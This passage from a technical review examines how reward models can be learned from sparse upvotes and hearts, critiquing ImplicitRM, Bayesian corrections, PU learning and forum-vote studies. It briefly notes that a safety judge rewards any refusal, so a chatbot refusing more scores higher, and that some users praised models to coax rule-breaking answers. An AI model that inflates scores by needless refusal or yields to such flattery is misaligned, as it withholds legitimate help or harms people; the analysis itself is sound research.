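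Wang, Yang and colleagues also remove parts of the method to see which ones matter. In one variant, they set the probability of the positive-passive group to zero and rescale the others. In another, they freeze the voting network. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which variant got which scores, but the two variants score 0.24 and 0.22 on HelpSteer, 0.45 and 0.39 on UltraFeedback, and 0.68 and 0.65 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

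These results are puzzling whichever variant each one belongs to. If no silent response can be positive-passive, every silence counts as a dislike, and the liking network's loss is the same as the naive model's. One variant should therefore match the naive model, but on UltraFeedback both exceed it by at least 0.25. If tuning or early stopping explains this gap, it could also explain much of ImplicitRM's total lead of 0.37. Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude from the frozen network's lower score that propensities vary between responses. In data with a constant propensity, a simpler explanation is that an untrained network outputs the wrong constant.

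Because the losses are symmetric, the voting and liking networks can swap roles. With constant propensity, the voting network could predict liking while the liking network outputs α, which would fit the votes perfectly but give an R² of zero or less. The reported runs scored high, so this did not happen in them. Wang, Yang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size on a validation set, but they do not state whether it contained true labels. If it did, the tuning would have discarded runs that reached the wrong solution, and a developer with only upvotes could not do the same.

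The strongest evidence for ImplicitRM comes from policy training. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained two chatbots for 20 steps using reward models fitted to PKU-SafeRLHF. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then judged the chatbots' answers to harmful requests.

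| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, naive | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, best alternative | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ImplicitRM | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 4B, naive | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B, best alternative | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 4B, ImplicitRM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Standard GRPO divides out the scale of the scores, so correcting predictions that are uniformly too small cannot explain these gains. They probably reflect better rankings. But the table has no margins of error and no scores for the chatbots before training. The judge also counts any refusal as safe, so a chatbot that learned to refuse more often would score higher even if its other answers became less useful.

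### Estimating quality from sparse thumbs

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* aims to estimate the share of a chatbot's responses that are good, using both thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The experiment takes 20,000 UltraFeedback responses to 5,000 prompts and counts a response as good if GPT-4 scored it 7 or more, which makes 62% of them good. An algorithm groups the prompts into 18 topics and discards the 49% of responses whose prompts fit none of them.

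This simulator does vary the propensity. Depending on the topic, between 2% and 12% of users who receive a good response leave a thumbs-up. Users who receive a bad response are up to ten times as likely to leave feedback, and this factor also varies by topic. The resulting feedback covers 17% of responses, and only 26% of it is positive.

The study fits five Bayesian models, which combine the data with a prior (a probability distribution that expresses the analyst's beliefs before seeing the data). The models differ mainly in their assumptions about response rates.

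| Assumption about response rates | Estimated share of good responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw share of thumbs-up) | 0.26 | |
| Same for good and bad responses within a topic | 0.36 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Differ between good and bad, same in every topic | 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| As above, with one quality level for all topics | 0.37 | 0.19 to 0.59 |
| Differ by topic, vague priors | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.53 |
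| Differ by topic, informative priors | 0.55 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| True value | 0.62 | |

Only the model with informative priors has an interval that includes the true value. Its priors centre the thumbs-up rate for good responses on 7%, and the ratio between the response rates for bad and good responses on 2.5. In 50 repetitions with new random response rates, its interval included the true value every time, while the interval from the model that assumes equal rates never did. However, its intervals were typically 0.40 wide, which is too wide to tell a mediocre chatbot from a good one.

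The informative priors also match the simulator closely. The simulated thumbs-up rates for good responses run from 2% to 12% and average 7%, the centre of the prior. Users left a thumbs-up on 4.4% of all responses, and dividing that by 7% gives 0.62 with no further modelling. The experiment therefore shows that the correction works when the assumed propensity is already roughly right. When the simulator made users equally likely to respond to good and bad responses, contrary to the prior, the model's error was 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the raw average.

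The study recommends setting the priors for a real chatbot by assuming that about half of its responses are good. The prior for the thumbs-up rate is then centred on twice the observed share of responses with a thumbs-up, and the prior for the ratio is centred on the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. For example, if 5% of responses get a thumbs-up and 1% get a thumbs-down, the centres are 10% and 0.2. A quality of one half then fits both counts exactly, because a 10% thumbs-up rate on the good half gives 5% and a 2% thumbs-down rate on the bad half gives 1%. This is true for any counts, so the method pulls the quality estimate toward one half however good the chatbot is.

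The study argues that the assumption is harmless. If the true share of good responses is between 0.3 and 0.7, a 5% thumbs-up rate implies that users give a thumbs-up to between 7% and 17% of good responses, and the priors are wide enough to allow for that. But this range only restates the uncertainty about how many responses are good. The circularity is even clearer with upvotes alone, because if the labelling rate for good responses is set to twice the upvote rate, the estimated share of good responses is always one half.

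The model with informative priors and the one that assumes equal response rates predicted held-out feedback about equally well, with scores of −133.6 and −134.7, but their quality estimates were 0.55 and 0.36. The study recommends choosing a correction by testing it on simulated data with a known answer rather than by how well it predicts feedback. This is sound advice as long as the simulation does not share the correction's assumptions.

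### Robots, and successes that count as failures

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) treated part of a reward model's training data as unlabelled before the idea was used in chatbots. It applied the idea to robots that learn by imitation. In generative adversarial imitation learning, the standard method, a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the robot's, and the robot earns reward for behaviour that the classifier attributes to the expert. Everything the robot does counts as a negative example. This works while the robot is incompetent. Once the robot begins to succeed, the classifier can separate the two sources only by irrelevant details such as lighting, and it penalises the robot's successes along with its failures.

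Xu and Denil treat the robot's behaviour as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. With π as the share of successes, their classifier minimises

π·R₁(expert) + max(−β, R₀(robot) − π·R₀(expert)),

where R₁ is the average cost of predicting success and R₀ the average cost of predicting failure. Subtracting π·R₀(expert) removes the estimated contribution of the robot's successes, leaving the cost on its failures. The max limits the negative cost estimates that arise when a flexible network memorises its examples, with β allowing some slack for small batches. This is the nnPU loss that also appears in the comparison with ImplicitRM.

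The tasks were a standard walking benchmark and two robot-arm tasks, lifting an object and stacking cubes, with 50 to 200 expert demonstrations for each. Xu and Denil report large improvements over a strong version of the standard method. They could measure success directly because the environment supplied a true reward.

They also acknowledge that π should rise as the robot improves, but they keep it fixed. A chatbot has the same problem, since training changes the share of its responses that people like. The formula also relies on the expert's successes being representative of all successes. If the robot finds a good solution that the expert never uses, no positive example resembles it, and the classifier will tend to treat it as a failure. A reward model trained on upvotes makes the same mistake with kinds of good responses that nobody upvotes.

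### How researchers evaluate PU methods

PU researchers often use true labels to choose settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared 17 PU methods under uniform conditions on two image datasets and two smaller ones. They found that many earlier papers had used validation data with known negatives, which are not available in a real PU problem. They name LaGAM, the best alternative to ImplicitRM on PKU-SafeRLHF, as one example.

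The way a method's settings are chosen can greatly affect its accuracy. On one image task, Holistic-PU had an accuracy of 82% when its settings were chosen using true labels, but only 50%, the same as guessing, when they were chosen using an accuracy estimate computed from positive and unlabelled data. Most methods lost only a few points. No method was best in every test, and some early, simple methods did about as well as later ones.

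The benchmark also measures how much accuracy methods lose when they apply formulas meant for two separate samples to a single batch with some labels hidden. Returning the labelled positives to the unlabelled set when computing that set's loss raised accuracy on the same task from 80% to 86% for uPU, an early unbiased method, and from 82% to 86% for nnPU. The ImplicitRM experiment uses both methods as baselines and hides labels within a single batch, but Wang, Yang and colleagues do not report making this adjustment. ImplicitRM's lead over nnPU on HelpSteer is small enough that the adjustment might remove it.

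The benchmark keeps the propensity constant, whereas *PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder case in which some kinds of positive are more likely to be labelled than others. It weights each labelled positive by the inverse of its estimated propensity and rescales the weights to sum to one, so an error that multiplies every propensity by the same factor cancels out. When labelling was uneven, adding these weights to nnPU raised its accuracy from 88% to 92% on handwritten digits and from 82.5% to 83.3% on photographs. On brain data from Alzheimer's research, the gain was 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

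This success may not carry over to chatbots. Wang, Chen and colleagues estimate the propensity by training a network to separate labelled from unlabelled examples, and push its outputs to sum to the number of labelled examples. Such a network estimates the upvote rate s(x), not the labelling propensity e(x). The two are almost the same for positive digits, because everyone agrees that a clear picture of a 4 is a 4 and so η(x) is close to 1, but they differ for responses that people disagree about.

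This procedure would weight each vote for A by 1/0.008 and each vote for B by 1/0.020. The 4,000 votes for A and the 10,000 for B would then both have a total weight of 500,000, the number of responses of each kind. Given the correct overall liking rate of 60%, the method would estimate that users like both kinds 60% of the time. That is better than ranking B first, but still wrong, because users like A twice as often as B.

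Correcting for uneven labelling can also reduce accuracy when labelling is even. In the constant-propensity benchmark of Wang, Wu and colleagues, PUe scored 78% on the first photograph task, compared with 80% for uPU without weights.

### What a simulated vote can test

None of these simulations includes the problem that A and B illustrate, where a feature of the response makes users like it less but upvote it more. ImplicitRM almost certainly uses a constant voting propensity. The UltraFeedback study varies the propensity by topic, but responses to the same prompt share a topic, so its simulated users are equally likely to upvote any two good answers to the same question. PUe's labelling is uneven, but it uses images whose class is hardly in doubt.

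A researcher could easily run the missing experiment by taking several rated responses to each prompt, giving liked responses with a warm ending five times the usual chance of a vote, and lowering the overall voting rate to about 1%. They would then choose each method's settings without any true labels and measure how often the reward model ranks the better response first. This would show whether ImplicitRM or any other method can correct this kind of bias. Adding simulated users who vote more and have unusual tastes would show how quickly the method fails when labelling is not ignorable.

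Such an experiment can show whether an estimator works when its assumptions hold, and how badly it performs when they fail in a specified way. But the researcher would have made up the fivefold difference. The ratings contain no information about which responses people would have upvoted, so they are equally compatible with a simulator that uses a constant propensity and one that favours farewells. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to observe people deciding what to rate.

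## Experiments on how people choose what to rate

Researchers can study how people decide what to rate by comparing ratings people volunteer with ratings they give on request. If the same people supply both, and the researchers pick the requested items at random, a difference between the two sets probably reflects how people chose the volunteered items.

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) allows the chance of observing a rating to depend on recorded features, on unrecorded ones such as a friend's recommendation, and on the rating itself. When a reward model corrects for how people choose what to rate, it can correct only for the influence of the recorded features.

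### Songs that people chose to rate

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007) reports a 2006 study of listeners to LaunchCast, a Yahoo! internet radio service that used their one-to-five-star song ratings to decide what to play them. The researchers surveyed listeners about their rating habits, then asked each one to rate ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000. Listeners could play a thirty-second clip of each song. The study drew 35,786 people, but most of the analysis covers 5,400 who had already volunteered at least ten ratings, so it describes people who rate fairly often.

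Four and five stars were many times more common among the volunteered ratings than among the ratings of random songs. Ratings of the same song also differed markedly between the two sets, so the gap did not arise only because people chose better songs to rate. In about 1,700 cases the same person had rated the same song in both sets, and the two ratings agreed well, so listeners had not simply become harsher in the study.

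In the survey, 65% of listeners said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. The table compares two measures of this effect. The upper row gives, for each of five opinions of a song, the share of listeners who said they rate such songs "very often" when they hear them. The lower row gives the chance that a listener had volunteered a rating for a song, given the number of stars they would award it. Marlin and colleagues estimated these chances from 400 listeners by comparing how often each star value appeared in the volunteered ratings and in the random ones. The five opinions correspond only approximately to the five star values.

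| | Hate (1 star) | Don't like (2) | Neutral (3) | Like (4) | Love (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say they rate such songs "very often" | 78% | 64% | 37% | 73% | 94% |
| Estimated chance of a volunteered rating | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

In the upper row, listeners say they rate songs they hate almost as readily as songs they love, but the lower row rises sixteenfold from one star to five. The station's choice of songs probably explains most of this difference. The survey covered songs that people hear, whereas the lower row also counts songs the station never played to them, and the station favoured songs they were likely to enjoy. The upper row is the closer analogy for chatbot users, who have normally seen a response before deciding whether to vote, although it relies on self-reports.

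For upvotes, only the last two columns matter, because users who dislike a response don't upvote it. Listeners were 1.3 times as likely to report rating "very often" for songs they love as for songs they like, and in the lower row the ratio is 3.6. Even the smaller ratio could change a ranking. If users who love a response were 1.3 times as likely to vote as users who like it, a response that 50% of users love would get more votes than one that 60% merely like.

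This is evidence, though not proof, that whether listeners rate a song depends directly on how much they like it, in which case a correction based only on features would fail. Marlin and colleagues point out that the distributions of ratings could differ even if the data were missing at random, since the chance of a rating might depend only on information already recorded. For example, the station chose songs partly based on the listener's earlier ratings, which Yahoo! had recorded. Marlin and colleagues still regard the ratings and survey answers together as compelling evidence that the data are not missing at random.

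They also measured how much the selection affects prediction. They trained a model on volunteered ratings without accounting for how people chose what to rate, and its predictions of the random ratings were off by 1.21 stars on average. Giving a similar model the chances in the lower row cut the error to 0.71. When the model had to learn those chances itself, starting from a prior centred on the right values, it still beat the first model, but its error was far above 0.71. It tended to settle on a solution in which almost every missing rating was a two. Volunteered ratings were not enough to separate opinions from rating habits, even though they included low ratings, which upvotes lack.

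### Choosing what to look at

Schnabel and colleagues collected a smaller dataset by building a simulated online shop with 300 coats and asking 290 workers on Amazon's crowdworking site to find the coat they most wanted to buy. Each worker then had to rate 24 of the coats they had explored and 16 that the researchers picked at random. The dataset therefore isolates the workers' choice of which coats to look at, and doesn't capture a chatbot user's option of liking a response without rating it.

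Schnabel and colleagues tested a method that weights each volunteered rating by the inverse of its estimated chance of appearing. This is possible because people give low ratings as well as high ones. For the coats, the researchers estimated the chances from visible features, such as the worker's age group and the coat's colour. For the Yahoo! songs, they used the star value and 5% of the random ratings. The table gives the mean squared error on the remaining random ratings.

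| | Chances estimated from | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coats | features of worker and coat | 1.202 | 1.093 |
| Yahoo! songs | star value, plus some random ratings | 1.891 | 0.989 |

The weights cut the error by 9% for coats and by 48% for songs, so visible features captured at least some of the selection among coats. The larger gain for songs does not show that the star value is generally more informative than features, because the datasets differ in many other ways. The coat experiment also doesn't establish how much bias the features did not capture. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) reports that bias in these data affects testing as well as training, based on a large gap between models' measured performance on self-selected coats and on a randomised benchmark.

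*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger dataset, from an experiment in which users did not choose what to look at. For two weeks, the Chinese video app Kuaishou replaced some of the videos in people's feeds with randomly picked ones, without telling them. The data cover 1,186,059 of these insertions, 27,285 users and 7,583 videos, and include 12 kinds of reaction, among them likes, a "hate" signal and viewing time.

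Like a chatbot user, someone who receives a random video has not selected it but still decides whether to press the like button. Random exposure therefore does not separate the liking rate from the labelling propensity. Researchers might use the other reactions to help separate them, for example by comparing people who pressed like with people who did not, among those who watched a video to the end. Gao and colleagues present the data as a resource for other researchers and don't report such a comparison.

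### How one vote affects the next

On public sites, people also see how others have voted. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, measured how this affects ratings on a news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments (a count reported by MIT News) to receive an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither. The next viewer of a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next viewer of an untreated comment, and the artificially upvoted comments had final ratings 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes led to some further downvotes, but also to enough upvotes to cancel them out. The upward effect appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, information technology, fun or general news.

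An extra upvote could raise the score by bringing in people with different tastes or by changing how people vote. In a blog post about the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), Taylor says the team separated these explanations by following the same users over time. The artificial votes led more people to vote and changed the proportion of upvotes within groups of users, but the team found little evidence that they attracted a different type of person. This is mildly encouraging for ignorability, since it suggests that a prompt to vote can raise turnout without making the voters less representative. However, the team could check only for differences between people that it was able to identify.

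A similar experiment on Reddit, a site where users vote on posts and comments, gave different results. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, randomly added an upvote, a downvote or nothing to 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, and checked the scores four days later. They subtracted their own votes before comparing the groups.

| Artificial vote | Effect on final score of posts | Effect on final score of comments |
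|---|---|---|
| Upvote | +11.0% | no clear increase |
| Downvote | −5.2% | −37.4% |

On comments, the upvote had little effect and the downvote did lasting damage, the reverse of what Muchnik and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Reddit ranks items by score, so an artificial vote changes how many people see an item as well as what they think of it. The site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by time, so a vote there did not change how many people saw a comment.

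A reward model trained on forum votes could take as input the score displayed when each person voted, and a developer could then use it to make predictions with no score displayed. In private chats, other people's votes can't influence a user's vote this way, because the user doesn't see them.

### Position and reputation

An item's position on a page can matter more than an extra vote. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) studied Hacker News, a technology site where users can upvote stories but not downvote them. He selected stories that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within 30 minutes of submission. Whether such a story first appeared on page one, two or three depended mostly on which other stories were competing with it. The median final score was 35 for stories that started on page one, 5 for page two and 4 for page three.

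Stoddard then used the votes that stories gained as they moved up and down the page to estimate how many votes each would have received if all had been equally visible. The correlation between this estimate and the actual score ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across Hacker News and five Reddit communities, so the most popular stories were usually among the best by this measure. The estimate covers only stories that attracted a reasonable amount of attention. Of about 5,000 stories submitted to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. For Hacker News, the estimate is also effectively an upvote rate corrected for position, rather than the rate at which readers liked a story.

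*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) came closer to measuring liking itself. It used an online game that assigned players pairs of images from Reddit and asked which they preferred, before revealing the scores. The 2,660 players made 20,674 judgements on 400 pairs, about 50 per pair. The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. This rose to nearly 90% when one image had a low score and the other had one of the highest in its community.

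A large difference in votes therefore predicted preferences well, but smaller differences were much less reliable. The reason is unclear from the game, because Reddit scores also depend on position, timing, earlier votes and who chose to vote, and the players may have differed from the original voters. The results for pairs with closer scores may apply better to a chatbot's candidate answers to one prompt, although some of the causes of error on Reddit do not occur in a chat.

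Voters also respond to who wrote something. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, studied question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network, which display an author's reputation and badges beside each answer. They could not assign badges at random, so they used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that affects votes only through the badges. One of their instruments was the number of views on questions the author had answered, since popular questions bring more votes and so more badges. Their estimates of the effect of gold badges were 1.6 to 2.2 times those from ordinary regression. Their estimates of the effect of an answer's position were up to 1.9 times as high. Ordinary regression had overstated the influence of early votes.

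These results are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because the data can't confirm that the instrument affects votes only through the badge or position. An author who answers popular questions might also be better at writing popular answers. Badges and positions don't make feature-dependent labelling fail, because both are on the screen, so a site can record them and a reward model can take them into account.

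### Who votes, and what they read first

Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, asked Reddit users to install a browser extension that recorded their clicks and votes, to see what people do before they vote. Over a year, the extension recorded about 1.8 million interactions from 309 people. For half of these people, votes made up less than 1% of their interactions. How active someone was on the site explained only about 4% of the variation in how readily they voted.

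Uneven voting biases the estimates only if frequent voters also have different tastes, and this study does not measure whether they do. Because the participants were volunteers, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger examined how people vote rather than what they vote for.

The extension also showed that participants had opened neither the content nor the comments of 73% of the 41,540 posts they voted on. Some may have already read the linked article elsewhere, but many were probably voting on the headline. A reward model can learn the headline's effect because it is a visible feature, but approving of a headline is different from approving of the article. Similarly, a chatbot user might tap a heart after reading only a friendly opening paragraph, and a reward model that treats the vote as approval of the whole answer will give the rest too much credit. A developer could identify some of these votes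 by recording how far the user had scrolled.

### From public sites to private chats

Most of the effects that these experiments measured most precisely cannot occur in a private chat, which has no visible scores, competing posts from other authors or badges. Some related influences remain, such as how early a response comes in the conversation and whether the user asked for several versions of it. The developer's log normally contains this information, so the developer can include it in the reward model's input.

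People's reasons for voting also differ. LaunchCast ratings changed the music listeners heard, which gave them a reason to rate songs they hated as well as songs they loved. Reddit votes affect what others see. A heart in a chatbot may have no effect that the user can notice, so people who leave one may be unusually enthusiastic, or may just enjoy reacting to messages. The ratios in the Yahoo! study are therefore a poor guide to chatbots. Its broader finding, that people are more willing to rate what they feel strongly about, seems more likely to apply to chatbots, since it doesn't depend on an audience or a ranked list.

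There is still little direct evidence from chatbots. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined a chat tool for software developers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every response. Users rated about 200 turns, or 0.6% of the total, and these ratings appeared in about 2% of conversations. Users averaged 97 turns each, which implies roughly 350 users and an average of less than one rating per user. That is too few ratings to show which users vote or how their tastes differ.

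The study also classified the sentiment of users' messages. About 0.2% of turns were extremely negative and 0.03% extremely positive. Even if users had rated all of these turns, the turns would account for less than 40% of the ratings. So most ratings did not accompany strongly expressed feelings, although people can feel strongly about an answer without saying so.

Morandi and Viswanathan maintain in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that delight or failure prompts most feedback. If so, chatbot votes depend on how much users like a response, as song ratings seem to depend on how much listeners like a song. They also cite a deployed system in which some kinds of interaction were more than 28 times as likely to receive feedback as others. The kind of interaction is largely visible in the text, so a reward model could allow for this difference if the developer knew its size.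 But their evidence comes from an earlier publication on the same correction method.

Heart reactions raise the same question. Han and colleagues chose them as a training signal partly because they correlate with longer-term measures such as whether users return. That supports treating hearts as a sign of satisfaction, but the correlation could arise even if the people who leave hearts have unusual tastes. To check, a developer would have to learn what users who left no heart thought of the same responses.

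## Reward models fitted to real votes

Most of the votes available to outside researchers come from public forums. The question-and-answer network Stack Exchange publishes its questions, answers and vote counts, while chatbot companies keep most of their logs private. Forum readers can also vote answers down, and the recorded score is upvotes minus downvotes, so forum votes are not strictly positive-only feedback.

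### From vote counts to training pairs

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each Stack Exchange answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer. An acceptance therefore counts for about as much as doubling the votes. Answers with a negative count scored −1. They paired answers to the same question that had different scores and trained a model to rate the higher-scoring one above the other. The rounding discards many small differences. Answers with 5 to 10 upvotes all score 3 and those with 11 to 21 score 4, so an answer with 6 upvotes and one with 9 don't form a pair. For Reddit, they paired comments in the same thread and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. The training data contained 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit.

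Askell and colleagues used the votes for a middle stage of training, between learning to predict text and learning from a small set of human comparisons, and did not treat the result as a finished reward model. This stage raised accuracy when only 500 or 5,000 comparisons were available, at least in models with more than about a billion parameters. But the models seemed to have to unlearn part of the forum ranking afterwards. Replacing the rankings with simple "good" and "bad" labels raised later accuracy by about 5 points with 500 comparisons and 2 points with 5,000.

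Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, applied the same idea on a larger scale at Alibaba's Qwen team. They trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, ranked by upvotes minus downvotes, with an acceptance counted as one extra upvote. They then fine-tuned these models on conventional comparisons. Adding the Stack Exchange stage to Alibaba's own training pipeline improved results on its internal evaluations by 4% to 8%. Post-training now often also includes synthetic data that developers generate from written specifications, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?*, although human feedback still has a central role.

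### What pairing removes

Suppose m people read an answer. Let d(x) be the probability that a reader who dislikes the answer votes it down, which is the counterpart of the labelling propensity e(x) for readers who like it. The expected net score is

m·[η·e − (1 − η)·d].

Pairing answers to the same question cancels anything that depends only on the question, such as how many people visit the page. If the two answers also have equal readership and the same e and d, the answer with the higher η has the higher net score on average.

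Readership is rarely equal, though. Earlier answers have longer to collect votes, and answers that do well early move up the page and gain more readers. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which consists of pairs of Reddit comments, limits the advantage of extra time by keeping a pair only if the comment with more votes was posted later. That comment probably did not win because of its timing. But every winner in the dataset is then the later comment, so any wording typical of late comments, such as a reference to what others have already suggested, predicts winning whether or not readers like it.

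| Influence on votes | Does pairing within a thread remove it? | Does also requiring the winner to be later remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to the whole thread | yes | yes |
| Head start of earlier answers | no | yes |
| Position on the page and early votes | no | partly |
| Readers' greater readiness to vote for some kinds of answer | no | no |
| Unusual tastes of frequent voters | no | no |

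The last two rows matter most for a private chat, and for these, downvotes help more than pairing does. If people who dislike a plain correct answer (A) or a warm farewell (B) vote it down with the same probability d, A's net score per reader is 0.008 − 0.2d and B's is 0.020 − 0.6d. With no downvotes B leads, but A overtakes it once d exceeds 0.03. A forum where enough dissatisfied readers vote can therefore rank the two correctly even though its satisfied readers vote unevenly. A chatbot that collects only hearts lacks this correction, so results from forum-trained models probably overstate how well upvotes alone work.

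### What 15 million pairs taught

Wang, Lin and colleagues compared forums by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. One test used choices from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The Stack Exchange model agreed with 62.8% of these choices, the Quora model with 60.2% and the Reddit model with 55.1%. ArmoRM, an openly available reward model, also agreed with 60.2%. A model trained on votes from the mathematics board alone did as well as one trained on votes from all of Stack Exchange.

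This is good evidence that forum votes carry information about liking. Arena users choose between two answers, so an answer's tendency to attract votes matters less. Agreement of 63% is also better than it sounds, because people's choices on the site vary a lot. The highest figure in the study was 69% after an adjustment for style, from a 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 800,000 conventional comparisons. But the test does not separate liking from voting, because forum voters and Arena users may have different tastes, and the remaining errors could come from that as easily as from uneven voting.

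The votes helped most when comparisons were scarce. With about 7,000 comparisons for fine-tuning, starting from the forum model raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy at recognising correct mathematical solutions from 70% to 77%. With 800,000 comparisons, starting from the forum model raised accuracy from 79% to 83%. Comparisons are expensive to collect, whereas the votes already exist.

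Small differences in votes were also about as useful for training as large ones. A model trained on pairs one or two votes apart matched 63.1% of Arena choices, and one trained on pairs at least 11 votes apart matched 62.5%. In the GuessTheKarma experiment, however, players reliably agreed with Reddit scores only when the gap was large. The two findings are compatible because random errors in individual pairs tend to average out over a large training set, although a consistent tendency to vote for some kinds of answer does not.

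On Stack Exchange, longer answers tend to get more votes, and the models at first exaggerated this tendency. Early in training, a model picked the winner in 82% of the pairs where the winner was longer but in only 57% of those where it was shorter. As training went on, accuracy on the second group rose while accuracy on the first held steady, and the correlation between the models' choices and length fell toward the correlation between votes and length. Larger models relied on length less. More data can correct the models' exaggeration, but it would not remove any bias toward long answers in the votes themselves.

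More training data also improved only some abilities. The largest model became steadily better at detecting factual errors, off-topic replies and wrong solutions. On tests of subjective preference, the loss soon levelled off or rose. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute part of this to style, since their models' scores came to depend less on length and formatting, which Arena users and GPT-4 still favoured. Adjusting for style mostly restored the larger model's advantage, but extra data still did not help. They suspect that forum preferences conflict with the test preferences in other ways too. This suggests that votes are better evidence that an answer is correct than that users in general would enjoy it.

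### Upvotes without other labels

Both of these projects corrected the forum model with other human judgements. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, tested what happens without that correction. They trained a model with 220 million parameters on about 905,000 Stack Exchange questions, each with 3.4 answers on average. For each pair of answers, the loss was

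max(0, λ − [f(better) − f(worse)]),

where f is the model's score and λ is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their votes. An answer with ten times the votes therefore had to lead by at least one point.

This target depends on both the labelling propensity and the liking rate. If A and B had equal readership and no downvotes, the model would learn to score B at least 0.40 points above A.

On held-out questions, the upvote-only model scored ChatGPT answers based on relevant search results lower than human answers written for other questions. Rosset and colleagues suggest three causes: chatbots write in a different style from forum users, votes are noisy, and Stack Exchange threads contain few truly irrelevant answers. The third is a gap in coverage rather than a bias in voting, because readers can't vote against off-topic answers that nobody posts.

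Their repair was to construct pairs in which one answer should clearly be better:

- an answer to the question, against an answer to a related question;
- a ChatGPT answer written with search results, against one written without them;
- a sound answer, against a version with its facts deliberately corrupted;
- an answer based on relevant passages, against one based on irrelevant passages;
- a combination of the two most upvoted answers, against an answer with fewer votes.

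They had human raters judge samples of these pairs and dropped any type of pair in which raters preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time. To test the repaired models, they collected answers from several chatbots to 500 difficult research questions and had at least three raters compare each pair.

| Training data or judge | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| Upvotes only | 38.3% |
| Adding answers to related questions | 34.2% |
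| Adding answers with and without search results | 56.5% |
| Adding corrupted facts and irrelevant passages | 65.9% |
| Adding combined answers | 66.8% |
| GPT-4 as judge (ties in a further 8.9%) | 65.4% |

The upvote-only model agreed with raters 38% of the time, which means it systematically preferred answers they liked less, since noise in the votes would have pulled agreement toward 50%. For example, raters chose GPT-4's answer over ChatGPT's in 94% of cases, and the model agreed with them in only 28%.

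The votes seem to have ranked human answers fairly well. Raters preferred the most upvoted human answer to the worst one on the same question in 79% of 134 pairs. They preferred it to an answer to a different question in only 74% of 422 pairs, so 79% may be close to the highest agreement these raters could show. The model failed when it had to judge kinds of answer that the forum did not contain. Its small size may have contributed, since the smallest model in the Qwen study, with 1.5 billion parameters, did not generalise to any of the tests with objectively correct answers. A developer who trains on chatbot upvotes avoids the change from human to machine writing, but a new policy can still produce kinds of response that the old log lacks.

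The study does not separate liking an answer from voting for it. Comparing the model with raters reveals its errors, but uneven voting, unfamiliar style and missing examples could all cause them, and the repair does not estimate the propensity to vote. One part of the repair may still weaken that propensity's influence. Rosset and colleagues sampled the off-topic answers in proportion to their upvotes, so features that attract votes under any question, such as length or links, were common among the losing answers. A farewell that users upvote everywhere would lose some of its reward in the same way.

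### Feedback inside conversations

Chatbot users judge answers to their own questions, whereas forum readers mostly judge answers to other people's. Chatbot users often know things that a paid annotator cannot, such as what they meant by an ambiguous request. They also give a great deal of written feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined two public collections of chats: LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a site where people test models, and WildChat, from people who received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. In a sample of 34 WildChat conversations, 30 of the users' first follow-up messages contained feedback, such as a correction or a rephrased request.

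Praise was rare, however, and sometimes misleading. In the LMSYS data, the prompts that led to praise had lower average quality than randomly chosen prompts. Many were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, with users praising it to encourage harmful answers. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality, so the meaning of praise depended on who was using the system and why. The meaning of a heart may also depend on this, although a heart, unlike a compliment in the chat, does not influence the model's next reply.

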